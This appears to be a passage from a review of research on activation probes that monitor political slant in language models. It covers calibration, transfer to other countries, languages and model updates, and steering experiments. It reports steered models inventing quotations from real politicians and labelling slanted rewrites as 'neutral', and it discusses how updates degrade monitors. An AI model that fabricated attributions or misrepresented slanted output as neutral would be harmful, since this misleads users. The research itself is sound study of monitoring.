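With Tam's 84 prompts as the neutral texts, the average score is 0.169 and the standard deviation is 0.070. An alarm set at two standard deviations in either direction would go off below 0.03 and above 0.31. These numbers would suit only a monitor that takes its score at the same point as Tam, apparently before the model has written its answer. A monitor that scores whole answers needs neutral answers for calibration.

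The correction also does not work for other kinds of text. The average Republican tweet scores 0.080, which is 1.3 standard deviations below the average for these prompts, so it would fall left of neutral on the calibrated scale. Tweets and chatbot answers need separate zero points, and different topics may too.

It would be safer to calibrate the probe on texts that a politically mixed group of readers has judged to be balanced than on the model's usual answers. If a chatbot leans left and the operator subtracts its average score, the correction hides the lean that the monitor was supposed to detect. Kim and colleagues recruited three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans to rate some of their essays, and a similar panel could choose the neutral texts. If its members disagree, the operator can calibrate the probe on each group's choices separately and see how far the zero point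 moves.

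## Whether a probe works for other countries, languages, topics and model versions

Calibration on neutral texts shifts a monitor's zero point, but it cannot help if the probe's direction no longer follows political position. This may happen when an operator uses the probe on material from another country, language or topic, or when a developer updates the model. To test for it, researchers have to apply the fitted probe unchanged to the new material, as a monitor in use does. Many studies instead fit a new probe on the new material. A good result then shows that the model's activations contain the political information and that someone with labelled examples could build a monitor, but not that the old monitor still works.

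### From lawmakers to news outlets

Kim and colleagues applied their probes unchanged to 400 popular US news outlets. They used the prompt "Generate a statement from a news source in the United States", began the reply with the outlet's name and "reported that", and averaged the predictions of the probes on the 32 attention heads that had worked best on lawmakers. They compared these averages with scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates outlets from left to right. The Spearman correlation was 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

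In one respect this is a cleaner test than the one on lawmakers, because the researchers chose the heads before looking at any outlet. The correlations were 0.07 to 0.17 lower than for lawmakers. Vicuna had the highest correlation on lawmakers and the lowest on outlets, so a probe's accuracy on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on may be a poor predictor of how well it works on other material.

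No outlet has a congressional voting score, so the probes cannot have merely memorised such scores. But only the outlet's name differs between the prompts, and the model's training data probably includes many descriptions of Fox News as conservative. The model can associate the name with that reputation without processing any Fox articles. Some names, such as *The American Conservative*, state a position.

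Rough information about reputations would be enough to produce these correlations. If a probe sorts outlets correctly into k equally large groups from left to right, but orders the outlets within each group at random, the expected rank correlation is

1 − 1/k²

This gives 0.75 for two groups and 0.89 for three. A probe that distinguished only left, centre and right, and made some mistakes, could therefore reach 0.72 to 0.80.

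Ad Fontes calculates an outlet's score from individual articles, each rated by at least three analysts, including one each from the left, centre and right. Researchers could remove the outlets' names from such articles, run the text through the model and compare the probe's scores with the analysts' ratings. That would test whether the probe can detect slant in new text, as a monitor must.

A rank correlation also leaves the threshold untested. If every outlet scored 0.5 higher than a lawmaker with the same politics, the correlation would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on lawmakers could flag centrist outlets as conservative.

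### The European Parliament

Nourji fitted new probes for the European Parliament. The labels come from the political scientists Hix, Noury and Roland, who applied the NOMINATE method to votes in the 1999–2004 parliament. Nourji used the first dimension, which runs from left to right, for 695 members from 15 countries. The prompts differed from those for Congress only in the year and the name of the institution.

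| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021, best head | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Three US Congresses, 1999–2005, best head | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004, best head | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Similarity of head rankings, 2019–2021 Congress and European Parliament | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The European correlations are low. Since 57.1% of the members are right of zero on this scale, a probe that put every member on the correct side of zero but ordered each side at random would reach about 0.73. None of the three models' best heads reached that. The probes also fitted their training data better than new data by 0.075 to 0.169, compared with 0.010 to 0.023 for the 2019–2021 Congress.

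One possible reason is that the models' training data contains too little about politicians from about 25 years ago. Nourji tested this on the three Congresses from the same years and found correlations almost as high as those for 2019–2021, so how long ago the politicians served cannot be the main cause. It may still contribute for obscure politicians, since many American lawmakers of 1999 stayed in the news for years afterwards, while some members of the European Parliament may hardly appear in English text.

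Nourji suggests other causes, including sparse English coverage, the many languages in which Europeans write about these politicians, and a European left-right dimension that does not quite match the American one. The data cannot separate the effects of these causes. Broader multilingual training might explain why Llama-3.1 did best, but Qwen-2.5 also covers many languages and was only slightly better than Llama-2. Model outputs show a similar pattern. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (Qi, Lyu and Luo, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 simulated voters and public opinion more accurately in English-speaking countries than elsewhere, and in two-party systems than in multi-party ones.

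If one country elected mostly conservatives, the probe could also score its members by the nationality their names suggest. Nourji proposes repeating the analysis country by country, which would show whether this happens.

### Similar heads, possibly different directions

The last row of the table compares where in each model the information is. Nourji ranked all attention heads by how well they predicted position in Congress and then in the European Parliament, and correlated the two rankings. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.92, well above the 0.48 to 0.62 for comparisons with a name-reversal task.

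Two probes can use the same head but different directions. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, the first tracking American ideology and the second European ideology. The American probe will have the weights (1, 0) and the European probe (0, 1). Both are accurate, so the head ranks high in both lists, but the American probe's score contains no information about Europeans. A real head with 128 numbers has far more room for such differences.

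The similarity may also come partly from the prompts. The prompts for Congress and the European Parliament are nearly identical and both end in "said that", while the reversal prompt has different wording and ends before the reply begins. Heads that pass on information about a named speaker at the words "said that" would rank high for both legislatures even if the labels had nothing in common.

A direct test of transfer would apply the probe fitted to Congress to the European prompts without refitting it. If its scores ranked the Europeans from left to right, the two probes would share at least part of a direction. Nourji did not run this test, so the study does not show whether a monitor fitted to Congress would work in Europe.

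### What a single axis loses

Even a perfect left-right probe would not measure the second dimension of voting in the European Parliament, which separates supporters of European integration from opponents. A socialist who wants a federal Europe and one who wants less integration can have the same left-right score, so an answer that favours one of them on integration would look neutral.

A left-right monitor can also miss partisan text in a multi-party system, because one of the parties may be in the middle of the scale. In a two-party system, text that favours one party usually moves the score away from the middle. But if a chatbot recommended a centrist party in every answer, the monitor would score those answers near zero and raise no alarm.

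Kim and colleagues acknowledge that representing political positions on a line may not suit less polarised countries. They suggest representing each position as a mixture of several extreme ones. For example, a party could be 60% socialist, 30% green and 10% conservative. Because the shares add up to 100%, the possible mixtures of three extreme positions fill a triangle with the pure positions at its corners. If the corners are equally far apart, no line can preserve those distances, since one of any three points on a line lies between the other two. The triangle needs two dimensions, and in general k extreme positions need k − 1.

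An operator could instead measure agreement with each party separately. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) does this with models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice questionnaire, using

agreement = 100 · (1 − average squared difference ÷ 100²)

for answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model answers 75 to a question and every member of a party answers 25, their agreement on that question is 75. Across six parties, the eight models generally agreed most with parties on the left and least with those on the right, though some departed from this order. A set of probes, one for each party, could similarly give a text six scores. It would need labelled text from every party, including the small ones.

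Parliamentary records could supply such labels without relying on famous names. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and de Jong, 2026) compares models' predicted votes with the real votes of 15 Dutch parties on 2,701 motions, nine Norwegian parties on 10,584 and ten Spanish parties on 2,480. A researcher could also run the text of each motion through a model and fit probes that predict which parties supported it. Opposition parties sometimes vote against a motion for tactical reasons, so the labels would have some of the same faults as American voting scores.

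The meaning of left and right can also change within a country. Since 1996, Australian voters' views on race have come to explain more of where they place themselves between left and right, while their economic views explain less. A probe trained on material from the 1990s could therefore measure a different mix of issues from the one voters now have in mind.

### Other languages

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven open models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test. The test asks whether they agree with 62 statements and places the answers on an economic axis and a social one. Each language had 11 versions of the surrounding prompt. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, especially in English, but this pattern did not always hold in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian. In Turkish, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse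 model scored in the right-wing authoritarian quadrant, and the 32-billion-parameter version moved only towards the centre.

Fourteen languages form 91 pairs. In the larger Aya Expanse model, 53 pairs differed significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, 16 pairs differed significantly on the social axis and 13 on the economic axis.

The study fitted probes to only one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B. It trained them on English texts, with 1,280 examples each of liberal and conservative positions, so the best head's accuracy of 0.90 is a result for English. The researchers tested other languages by changing the model's output instead of reading its activations. At the most responsive heads, they calculated the difference between the average activations for the two ideologies and added a multiple of it while the model answered. These English vectors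 shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French as well as in English.

The intervention also made many answers unusable because the model refused or gave irrelevant replies. The figures below are for 256 heads at the middle of the three strengths compared.

| Average number of unusable answers | No intervention | Towards conservative | Towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
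| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The paper presents figures like these as counts in its tables but as percentages in one passage. If they are counts out of 62 statements, the liberal vector left fewer than half of the Turkish answers usable. The measured shift in Turkish is uncertain because the model might fail most often on particular topics, which would make the remaining answers unrepresentative. The Slovenian results show that language alone does not cause the problem.

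The shifts suggest that the English direction has some effect on political answers in the other languages. For monitoring, it matters more whether an English probe gives a Turkish conservative text a higher score than a Turkish liberal one, and whether the English threshold still fits, but the researchers measured neither.

Someone testing a probe in another language needs to separate a change in how well the probe works from a change in what the model writes. For *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large, the same political test in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the order on an axis reversed between English and either Spanish or French, though some of the reversals involved models with nearly equal positions. The general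 pattern persisted with independent translations, but the size of individual shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the wording. The paper also cites Weeber and colleagues, who used another questionnaire and found hardly any differences across five Western European languages.

If a probe's average conservatism score rises when a chatbot switches from English to French, the French answers may really be more conservative. To rule this out, researchers could have people translate existing texts and run both versions through the model. The politics of each text would stay nearly the same, so a consistent difference in score would suggest that the probe scores the two languages differently. Researchers would still need French readers to judge the texts, because a moderate American position on health insurance may be far to the right in France.

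### Topics and kinds of conversation

A political monitor also has to deal with many kinds of request. A slanted news summary may leave things out, while slanted voting advice may openly recommend a choice. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) tested how much such variety matters for three non-political concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training conversations, which included four to six kinds for each concept. For instruction-following, these included unjustified refusals and contradictions of a source the user had supplied.

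Checkervarty fitted probes to between 10 and 590 examples and described the improvement in AUC by the curve

A(n) = L + (U − L) ÷ (1 + (n/m)^−k)

where n is the number of examples, L the starting level, U the level that the curve approaches and k its steepness. At n = m, the probe has made half of its total gain. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following. With k = 1, a probe with 80 examples would have made 78% of its gain in the first two cases, but only 33% in the third.

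Instruction-following is not harder to learn within a single kind of conversation. When the training examples and the test were of the same kind, the median m was between 7 and 11 for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others:

| | High-stakes | Harmful replies | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on other kinds, generated conversations | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
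| AUC on other kinds, real conversations | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

An AUC of 0.59 for instruction-following on real conversations is little better than guessing. Such a probe might miss replies that contradict a source even if it were trained on thousands of unjustified refusals. Checkervarty therefore recommends listing the kinds of conversation a concept covers, generating some examples of each, and measuring how well a probe trained on one kind works on the others.

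These results don't show which of the three concepts political slant resembles. Hu and colleagues argue that a single left-right concept mixes up separate issues, which suggests that the range of training examples will matter. Researchers could train a probe on essays about immigration and test it on essays about taxes, then repeat the test with news summaries and voting advice. The probes trained on congressional tweets cover many topics but only one kind of writing. A few dozen labelled examples of each missing kind might fill that gap, but more tweets would not.

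### When the model changes

Even if users keep asking the same questions, the model may change. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or train it further for a particular purpose, while the monitor's weights stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how this affects four monitors, none of them political. Three detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and the fourth distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

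Duan fitted linear probes to two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, at six layers, with five random samples of the training data each. Duan then kept the probes fixed and updated the models in up to twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of further training that needs relatively little compute because it leaves the original weights in place and adds small matrices to them. The developer can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model. The study made 2,520 comparisons of a probe before and after an update.

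| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The 2,520 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only two models and many repeat nearly the same update. For example, merging the LoRA matrices makes almost no difference. The study's confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow, but the contrast between quantization and further training is large and appears in both models.

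Results also differed greatly between monitors. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the monitor that separates unsafe requests from similar but safe ones. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so for personal information, more than four fifths of the comparisons involving further training must have shown such a drop. This may be partly because some of the training taught the models to remove personal information from text. But safety training barely affected the monitor of unsafe requests, so training a behaviour does not always make the probe for it less accurate.

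A small drop in AUC can come with a larger drop in detection at a strict threshold. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024, while the share of cases detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. That detection rate normally uses a new threshold chosen for the updated model. A monitor that keeps its old threshold could do worse, because an update can shift every score up or down. In a small additional test, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes applied to the model's replies and by 0.030 for probes applied to the prompts. This difference would matter for monitors of political slant in answers.

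The information had mostly survived. When Duan fitted new probes to a selection of the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes could usually be repaired even without labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that turns a new activation h′ into an approximation of the old one. With w for the probe's weights, the repaired score is

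w · (A h′) = (Aᵀ w) · h′

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The repair is therefore equivalent to replacing the old weights w with new ones, Aᵀ w.

Of 216 comparisons tested, 111 needed repair, and this method succeeded in all 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70, which is a lenient rule for a probe that started at 0.95. The results were much better than the rule required. For personal information, the AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

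An operator who wants to use this method has to keep the old model, or at least its activations for a set of texts. The method also preserves the probe's faults. If a political probe responded to numbered lists before the update, the repaired version will respond to them too.

Further training is a particular concern for a political monitor because developers use it to change how a model handles political questions. After such training, a lower score could mean that the answers have become more balanced or that the probe has stopped working. An operator can distinguish the two by having both versions of the model process the same labelled political texts. If the new version's scores separate left from right as well as before, with the same average for neutral texts, the answers have probably changed. Tam's comparison of the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 has the same ambiguity.

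Replacing the model with one trained from scratch is a bigger change than any of these updates. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have residual streams of 4,096 numbers, so one model's probe could run on the other without an error. But the two models learned their internal coordinates separately, so the 500th number in one has no particular relation to the 500th in the other. The operator would need to fit a new probe or try a matrix like Duan's, which Duan tested only between versions of the same model.

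### Larger models

Kim and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, Tam, and Nourji all fitted political probes to models with at most 8 billion parameters. Nourji notes that the models people use most for political tasks tend to be much larger, and that the results may not hold for them. *Multilingual Political Views* tested the answers of models with up to 70 billion parameters, but fitted its probes to the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In a University of Chicago thesis, Zhang fitted probes to voting scores in Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, the families that Nourji also used, and also studied models that process images.

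Probes for other concepts work in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues used one on a model with 70 billion parameters, and Google runs them on Gemini. In Checkervarty's experiments, probes were generally more accurate on larger models, and probes could not learn instruction-following at all on a model with 1 billion parameters. A political probe would therefore plausibly be more accurate on a larger model, perhaps with better results for obscure European politicians.

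The settings of a small model's monitor would still not carry over to a larger model. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting advice questionnaire and found a preference for left-leaning parties that was strongest in the larger models, in line with the multilingual results. Larger models also tended to differ more between languages. Even if the method worked just as well on a larger model, an operator would have to refit the probe, choose its layer again and calibrate it separately for each language.

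## Changing the output by shifting activations along the probe's direction

Researchers have used a probe's direction to change what the model writes. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations, and in ablation they remove the part of each activation that lies along it. If the text changes as expected, the model probably uses the information the probe reads. An operator might also hope to use either method to correct a slanted answer instead of only flagging it. Unlike these interventions, a monitor only reads activations, so a faulty one can raise false alarms but cannot make an answer worse.

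### Steering and ablation

Kim and colleagues steer an attention head with the formula

new x = x + α · σ · θ

where x is the head's activation, θ the probe's weights, σ an estimate of the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α the strength. A positive α should make the text more conservative and a negative one more liberal. They make this change at the most predictive heads for every token that the model generates.

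Ablation subtracts just enough of the direction to bring the score to zero:

new x = x − (θ · x ÷ ‖θ‖²) · θ

Suppose a probe has the weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and gives the activation (1.2, 0.5, −1.0) a score of 0.4. With α = 2 and σ = 0.5, steering adds α × σ = 1 times the weights, which gives (1.7, 0.3, −0.9) and raises the score to 0.7. Ablation divides the original score by the squared length of the weights, 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33, and subtracts that multiple of the weights. This gives (0.53, 0.77, −1.13) and lowers the score to 0.

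The same α can shift activations by different amounts in different models, because the size of the shift also depends on σ and on the length of θ. If one model responds more than another at α = 20, the reason may be that its activations were shifted further.

A direction that is good for reading a feature can also be poor for steering it. In the earlier example of the angry tweets, the probe subtracts a number that tracks only anger from one that tracks both anger and Republican content, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding these weights to an activation raises the first number and lowers the second, as if the text were both more Republican and calmer. The difference of averages, here (1, 0), predicts party less accurately, but steering along it would not change the anger number.

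### Opinions on nine issues

Kim and colleagues had Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna write statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. They started each reply with "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that", so the models had to express an opinion. They shifted activations at seven strengths, from −30 to 30, and varied the number of attention heads they shifted across six values, from 16 to 96. GPT-4o rated one statement for each combination of model, issue, strength and number of heads, 1,134 in total, on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

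With 64 to 96 attention heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and the output's rated political slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering fewer heads had less effect. Squaring these correlations suggests that steering strength accounts for about 37% of the variation in slant ratings for Llama-2 and 15% for Vicuna. Differences between issues account for some of the rest. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least on issues such as free speech and trust in science, perhaps because people take a narrower range of positions on the latter.

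Ten people of mixed politics rated 21 of the essays to check GPT-4o's ratings. Their average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.952 with GPT-4o's. The intraclass correlation, which also falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores, was 0.91. The agreement is close, but the 21 essays are less than 2% of the total and all came from Llama-2. The raters judged only slant, so the check does not cover accuracy or consistency.

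Some of the steered text contradicts itself. At α = 20, Llama-2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, and in the next sentence that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Steering added a conservative position without removing the one the model would otherwise have taken.

Kim and colleagues also tested a nuclear energy law and the 2023 strike by American car workers. Both came after the cutoff of Llama-2's training data, so the model could not have memorised opinions about them. They gave the model a list of neutral facts about each event and had it write 21 essays per event. The correlations between strength and slant were 0.479 and 0.470, but with so few essays, each true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. The model's essays supported the energy law at α = −20 because it would cut emissions and help disadvantaged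 communities, and at α = 20 because the country should not depend on Russia and China for energy.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In Llama-2, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. Yet one head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' scores almost as well as the best head in the model. Its output may come too late to affect which political position the text takes, or the model may not use it for that purpose. The late layers also contain fewer of the most predictive heads, so the steering there may have been weaker overall.

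Strong steering damages the text. When α went beyond ±30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the responses from each of the three models to be coherent and comprehensive. At −50, Mistral began a statement about abortion and then repeated "or are not able to work" until the end of the response. The main experiment kept α within ±30, but some of the text generated at those limits may be broken.

### Reversed stances

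Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by shifting the residual stream at layer 18 along the direction she had fitted to congressional tweets. Each shift was 15 to 30% of the activation's length. If an activation of 4,096 numbers pointed in a random direction, its component along the fitted direction would typically be 1/√4096, or about 1.6%, of its length. Real activations are not random, but by this comparison even her smallest shift seems large.

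She used 150 unfinished sentences on contested subjects such as health care, taxes and affirmative action. The model completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the program more equitable and effective when she steered left, and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when she steered right. On a $15 minimum wage, it cited the Economic Policy Institute on the benefits for workers when steered left, and the libertarian Cato Institute on the costs for families when steered right.

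In other cases the tone changed more than the position. The model described Senator Bernie Sanders as "a champion of the working class" when steered left and as a representative of "the radical left" when steered right. It opposed repealing Obamacare in both directions, but quoted a Democratic senator when steered left and listed medical associations when steered right.

Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable, but she doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts led to a reversed position, a change in tone only, or no change. The five political examples she details are also less consistent than her description suggests. The right-steered answer on Obamacare does not take a conservative position. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the left-steered text has Barack Obama opposing the idea, while the right-steered text mentions "a power grab by Trump" and argues that a court of thirteen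 would be constitutional. Most readers would probably call the first text right-leaning and the second left-leaning.

These examples also don't include the unsteered completion of each sentence, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference came from steering left and how much from steering right. If word choice is partly random, two unsteered completions of the same sentence might differ too. Several completions per prompt, with and without steering, would show how much variation to expect.

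Steering also affected answers to questions with no explicit political content. Asked where in the United States to move, the left-steered model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, while the right-steered model listed Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa as affordable places. When asked about the American Dream, the model brought up the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered one way and a conservative radio show when steered the other. Advice on cars and home energy stayed much the same. An operator who steers every answer to reduce political slant could therefore also change advice that has little to do with politics.

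### Invented quotations

The most serious side effect Tam reports is that the steered model attributed invented statements to real people. With her weakest push to the right, the model quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks as saying that Medicare for All would mean a tax increase of 20 to 30%. Left-steered texts attributed statements to Obama and the former Senate leader Harry Reid. Other completions quoted doctors and public-health officials, including Anthony Fauci. Tam found no evidence that any of them had said these things.

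The speakers usually belonged to the side she had steered towards. She concludes that the direction also contains information about who speaks for each party. This match between speaker and side makes the quotations more plausible than random errors, and a reader who knows a politician's general views has little reason to doubt them.

It is less clear that the partisan push causes the model to invent quotations. Tam removed the partisan component at layer 18, and one of the resulting completions had a made-up byline for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley, including the date and time of day. The model may produce such text whenever it continues a sentence in the style of a news article, or whenever someone disturbs its activations. Counting false attributions in unsteered text and after random pushes of the same size would distinguish these explanations.

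### What ablation leaves behind

Ablation should remove slant in both directions, but it worked unevenly. On Sanders, the ablated model gave a plain biographical description. On Medicare for All, it still predicted "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument, and its text on repealing Obamacare still leaned left.

Tam offers three explanations. The lean may be spread over the model's weights rather than lie along one axis. The partisan representation may have several dimensions, and the probe may have found only the main one. Or later layers may restore the information from other parts of the activation.

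Ablation may also introduce a political shift, because it sets the score to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. If the scores in *The Neutral Mask* are on the same scale, ablation pushes a typical balanced answer 2.4 standard deviations to the left. An operator could instead set the score to the average for neutral texts of the same kind. That would avoid the unintended push but would not remove slant along other directions.

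### Why the same model also stayed balanced

In *The Neutral Mask*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote balanced text even when Tam shifted its activations along the sparse autoencoder feature for attacks on the Biden administration. This seems to contradict the experiment in which stances reversed, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

Shifting activations along the single feature raised the partisan score only about an eighth as much as shifting them along the full partisan direction, which combines many talking points. A shift towards criticism of Biden may have little effect on an answer about abortion.

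The strengths of the pushes may differ as well. Tam measured the feature pushes in fixed units and the pushes along the full direction as a share of the activation's length, so comparing them requires knowing that length. Models often respond little to weak steering and then suddenly to stronger steering, so a moderate difference in strength might be enough to change the result.

The prompt format is another possible reason. Many of the steered completions with invented quotations read like news articles or podcast descriptions, which are typical continuations of an unfinished sentence. The balanced answers in the other experiment read like chatbot replies. If Tam used the chat format only in that experiment, the training that makes a chatbot even-handed may have had more influence there. Steering the same prompts in both formats, along both directions and at several strengths, would show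 which of these differences matters.

### Judging, voting and rewriting

Steering may also affect tasks in which the model should not give its own opinion. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) applied Kim and colleagues' method to three such tasks in Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 political statements in the names of 40 lawmakers. The models then judged whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative.

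Llama-2 labelled most statements conservative when Zhang steered it strongly to the left, and labelled the same statements overwhelmingly liberal when Zhang steered it strongly to the right. Zhang attributes this to a shift in the model's own position, from which it then judges everything else. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and average label for different numbers of steered heads. A negative value means that steering left produced more conservative labels, as in Llama-2.

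| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

The signs follow Zhang's explanation of the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang codes liberal labels as 2 and conservative labels as −2. That coding would reverse all the signs, but the contrast between the models would remain.

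Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite, giving more liberal labels when steered left. Zhang suggests that Llama-3.1 represents political position and perceived bias along the same axis. However, the sign flips at 32 heads in Llama-3.1 and at 16 heads in Qwen-2.5, so the effect depends on the selection of heads as well as the model. A simpler explanation for the positive values is that steering left makes the word "liberal" more likely, regardless of the statement's content.

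The correlations look very high partly because Zhang calculated each one from only seven points, each the average over all the statements at one strength. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual labels. Suppose each step in strength moves the average label by 0.1, while individual labels vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. The correlation would be about 0.13 across individual labels, but about 0.90 across seven averages of 240 labels. A correlation near 1 means that the averages lie close to a line, but that line may be almost flat. These correlations are also not comparable with the 0.607 for Llama-2's essays, which comes from individual texts. With seven points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and five of the fifteen correlations are smaller than that.

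In the second task, the models chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". Zhang limited the steering strength to ±20 because ±30 often made the answers incoherent. As a liberal, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every setting. As a conservative, Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction, but Llama-2 chose Biden more often when steered to the right.

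In a master's thesis also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) describes Qwen-2.5 as shifting slightly to the right, whereas the earlier paper called its answers relatively flat. Zhang suggests that the assigned role already fixes the model's state so firmly that steering adds little, and that training towards helpful and acceptable answers favours Biden. But resistance to steering is partly desirable here, because the question is how a liberal would vote, and the answer should stay the same even if the model's own position moves.

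For the third task, Llama-2 rewrote the 240 statements in neutral language, and GPT-5 classified the results. The unsteered model did best. Steering at −30 moved the rewrites left, and steering at 30 moved them right. For example, when Zhang steered left, the rewrite of a sentence about the privacy and safety of transgender students added a reference to "systemic oppression", and when Zhang steered right, it trailed off into incoherent text. Llama-2 introduced both versions with "Here's a neutral version of the text", so a user would have no warning that the rewrite was slanted.

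### Steering to remove slant

In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) used steering to try to make models' answers more neutral. They turned statements from the Political Compass Test into pairs of opposing prompts and fitted logistic probes at five layers of 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek and Mistral models. They steered either one layer along its own probe's direction or all five layers along a weighted average of the five directions.

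Steering with the combined direction cut measured bias on social issues by about 50% but hardly changed it on economic issues. Single-layer steering reduced economic bias by up to 30% at layer 16 but had little effect on social bias. Both methods reduced bias most at a strength of 1.0. Stronger steering reduced it less, possibly because it pushed answers past neutral or disrupted the text.

These reductions depend on counts of keywords. For social issues, the score is

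bias = (progressive words − conservative words) ÷ (all such words)

The bias measure counts words such as "equality", "inclusion" and "diversity" as progressive, and words such as "traditional" and "heritage" as conservative. It therefore rates "Diversity and inclusion have gone too far" as completely progressive, even though the sentence criticizes both. An answer with none of the listed words scores zero, or no bias, so steering can reduce measured bias by making the model's answers vaguer. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that the word lists can miss subtle bias and that human evaluation is needed.

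A separate classifier also measured whether answers in Urdu agreed with the test's statements. After steering, Mistral's score fell from 2.5 to 0 on economic issues and from 1.23 to 0.5 on social ones. DeepSeek's economic score rose from −1.0 to 0 and its social score from −1.23 to 0.2. These scores support the result without relying on the same keywords, but they still measure agreement with short statements rather than the balance of a longer answer.

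Nadeem and colleagues tested whether steering harmed the text, deducting points for answers that were too short, too long, repetitive or ungrammatical. The combined direction lowered quality on Punjabi economic prompts. The quality score does not measure factual accuracy, so a fluent answer with an invented quotation would lose no points. Nadeem and colleagues also warn that overcorrection could suppress legitimate opinions, especially minority views.

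### Left and right do not respond equally

Steering left often affects the output differently from steering right by the same amount. In Zhang's rewriting task, steering left produced fluent progressive text, while steering right often produced broken sentences. Kim and colleagues found that on gun control and climate change, left-steered essays were much longer than right-steered ones. The models' unsteered essays already leaned liberal, so steering right moves them further from what they usually write, which may explain part of the difference.

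Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared two methods of steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B to the political right. Of 1,000 questions written to test political liberalism, they used 874 to find steering directions and held out 126 for evaluation. One method used the difference between average activations for opposing answers. The other built a direction from selected sparse autoencoder features.

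Gemma gave more conservative answers as the strength of the shift increased, and it answered every question. The main change in Llama was that it began to refuse or fail to give a usable answer. Averaged over the strengths, 5.5 to 10.5% of its responses had no usable answer, depending on the method and on whether the prompt included an argument.

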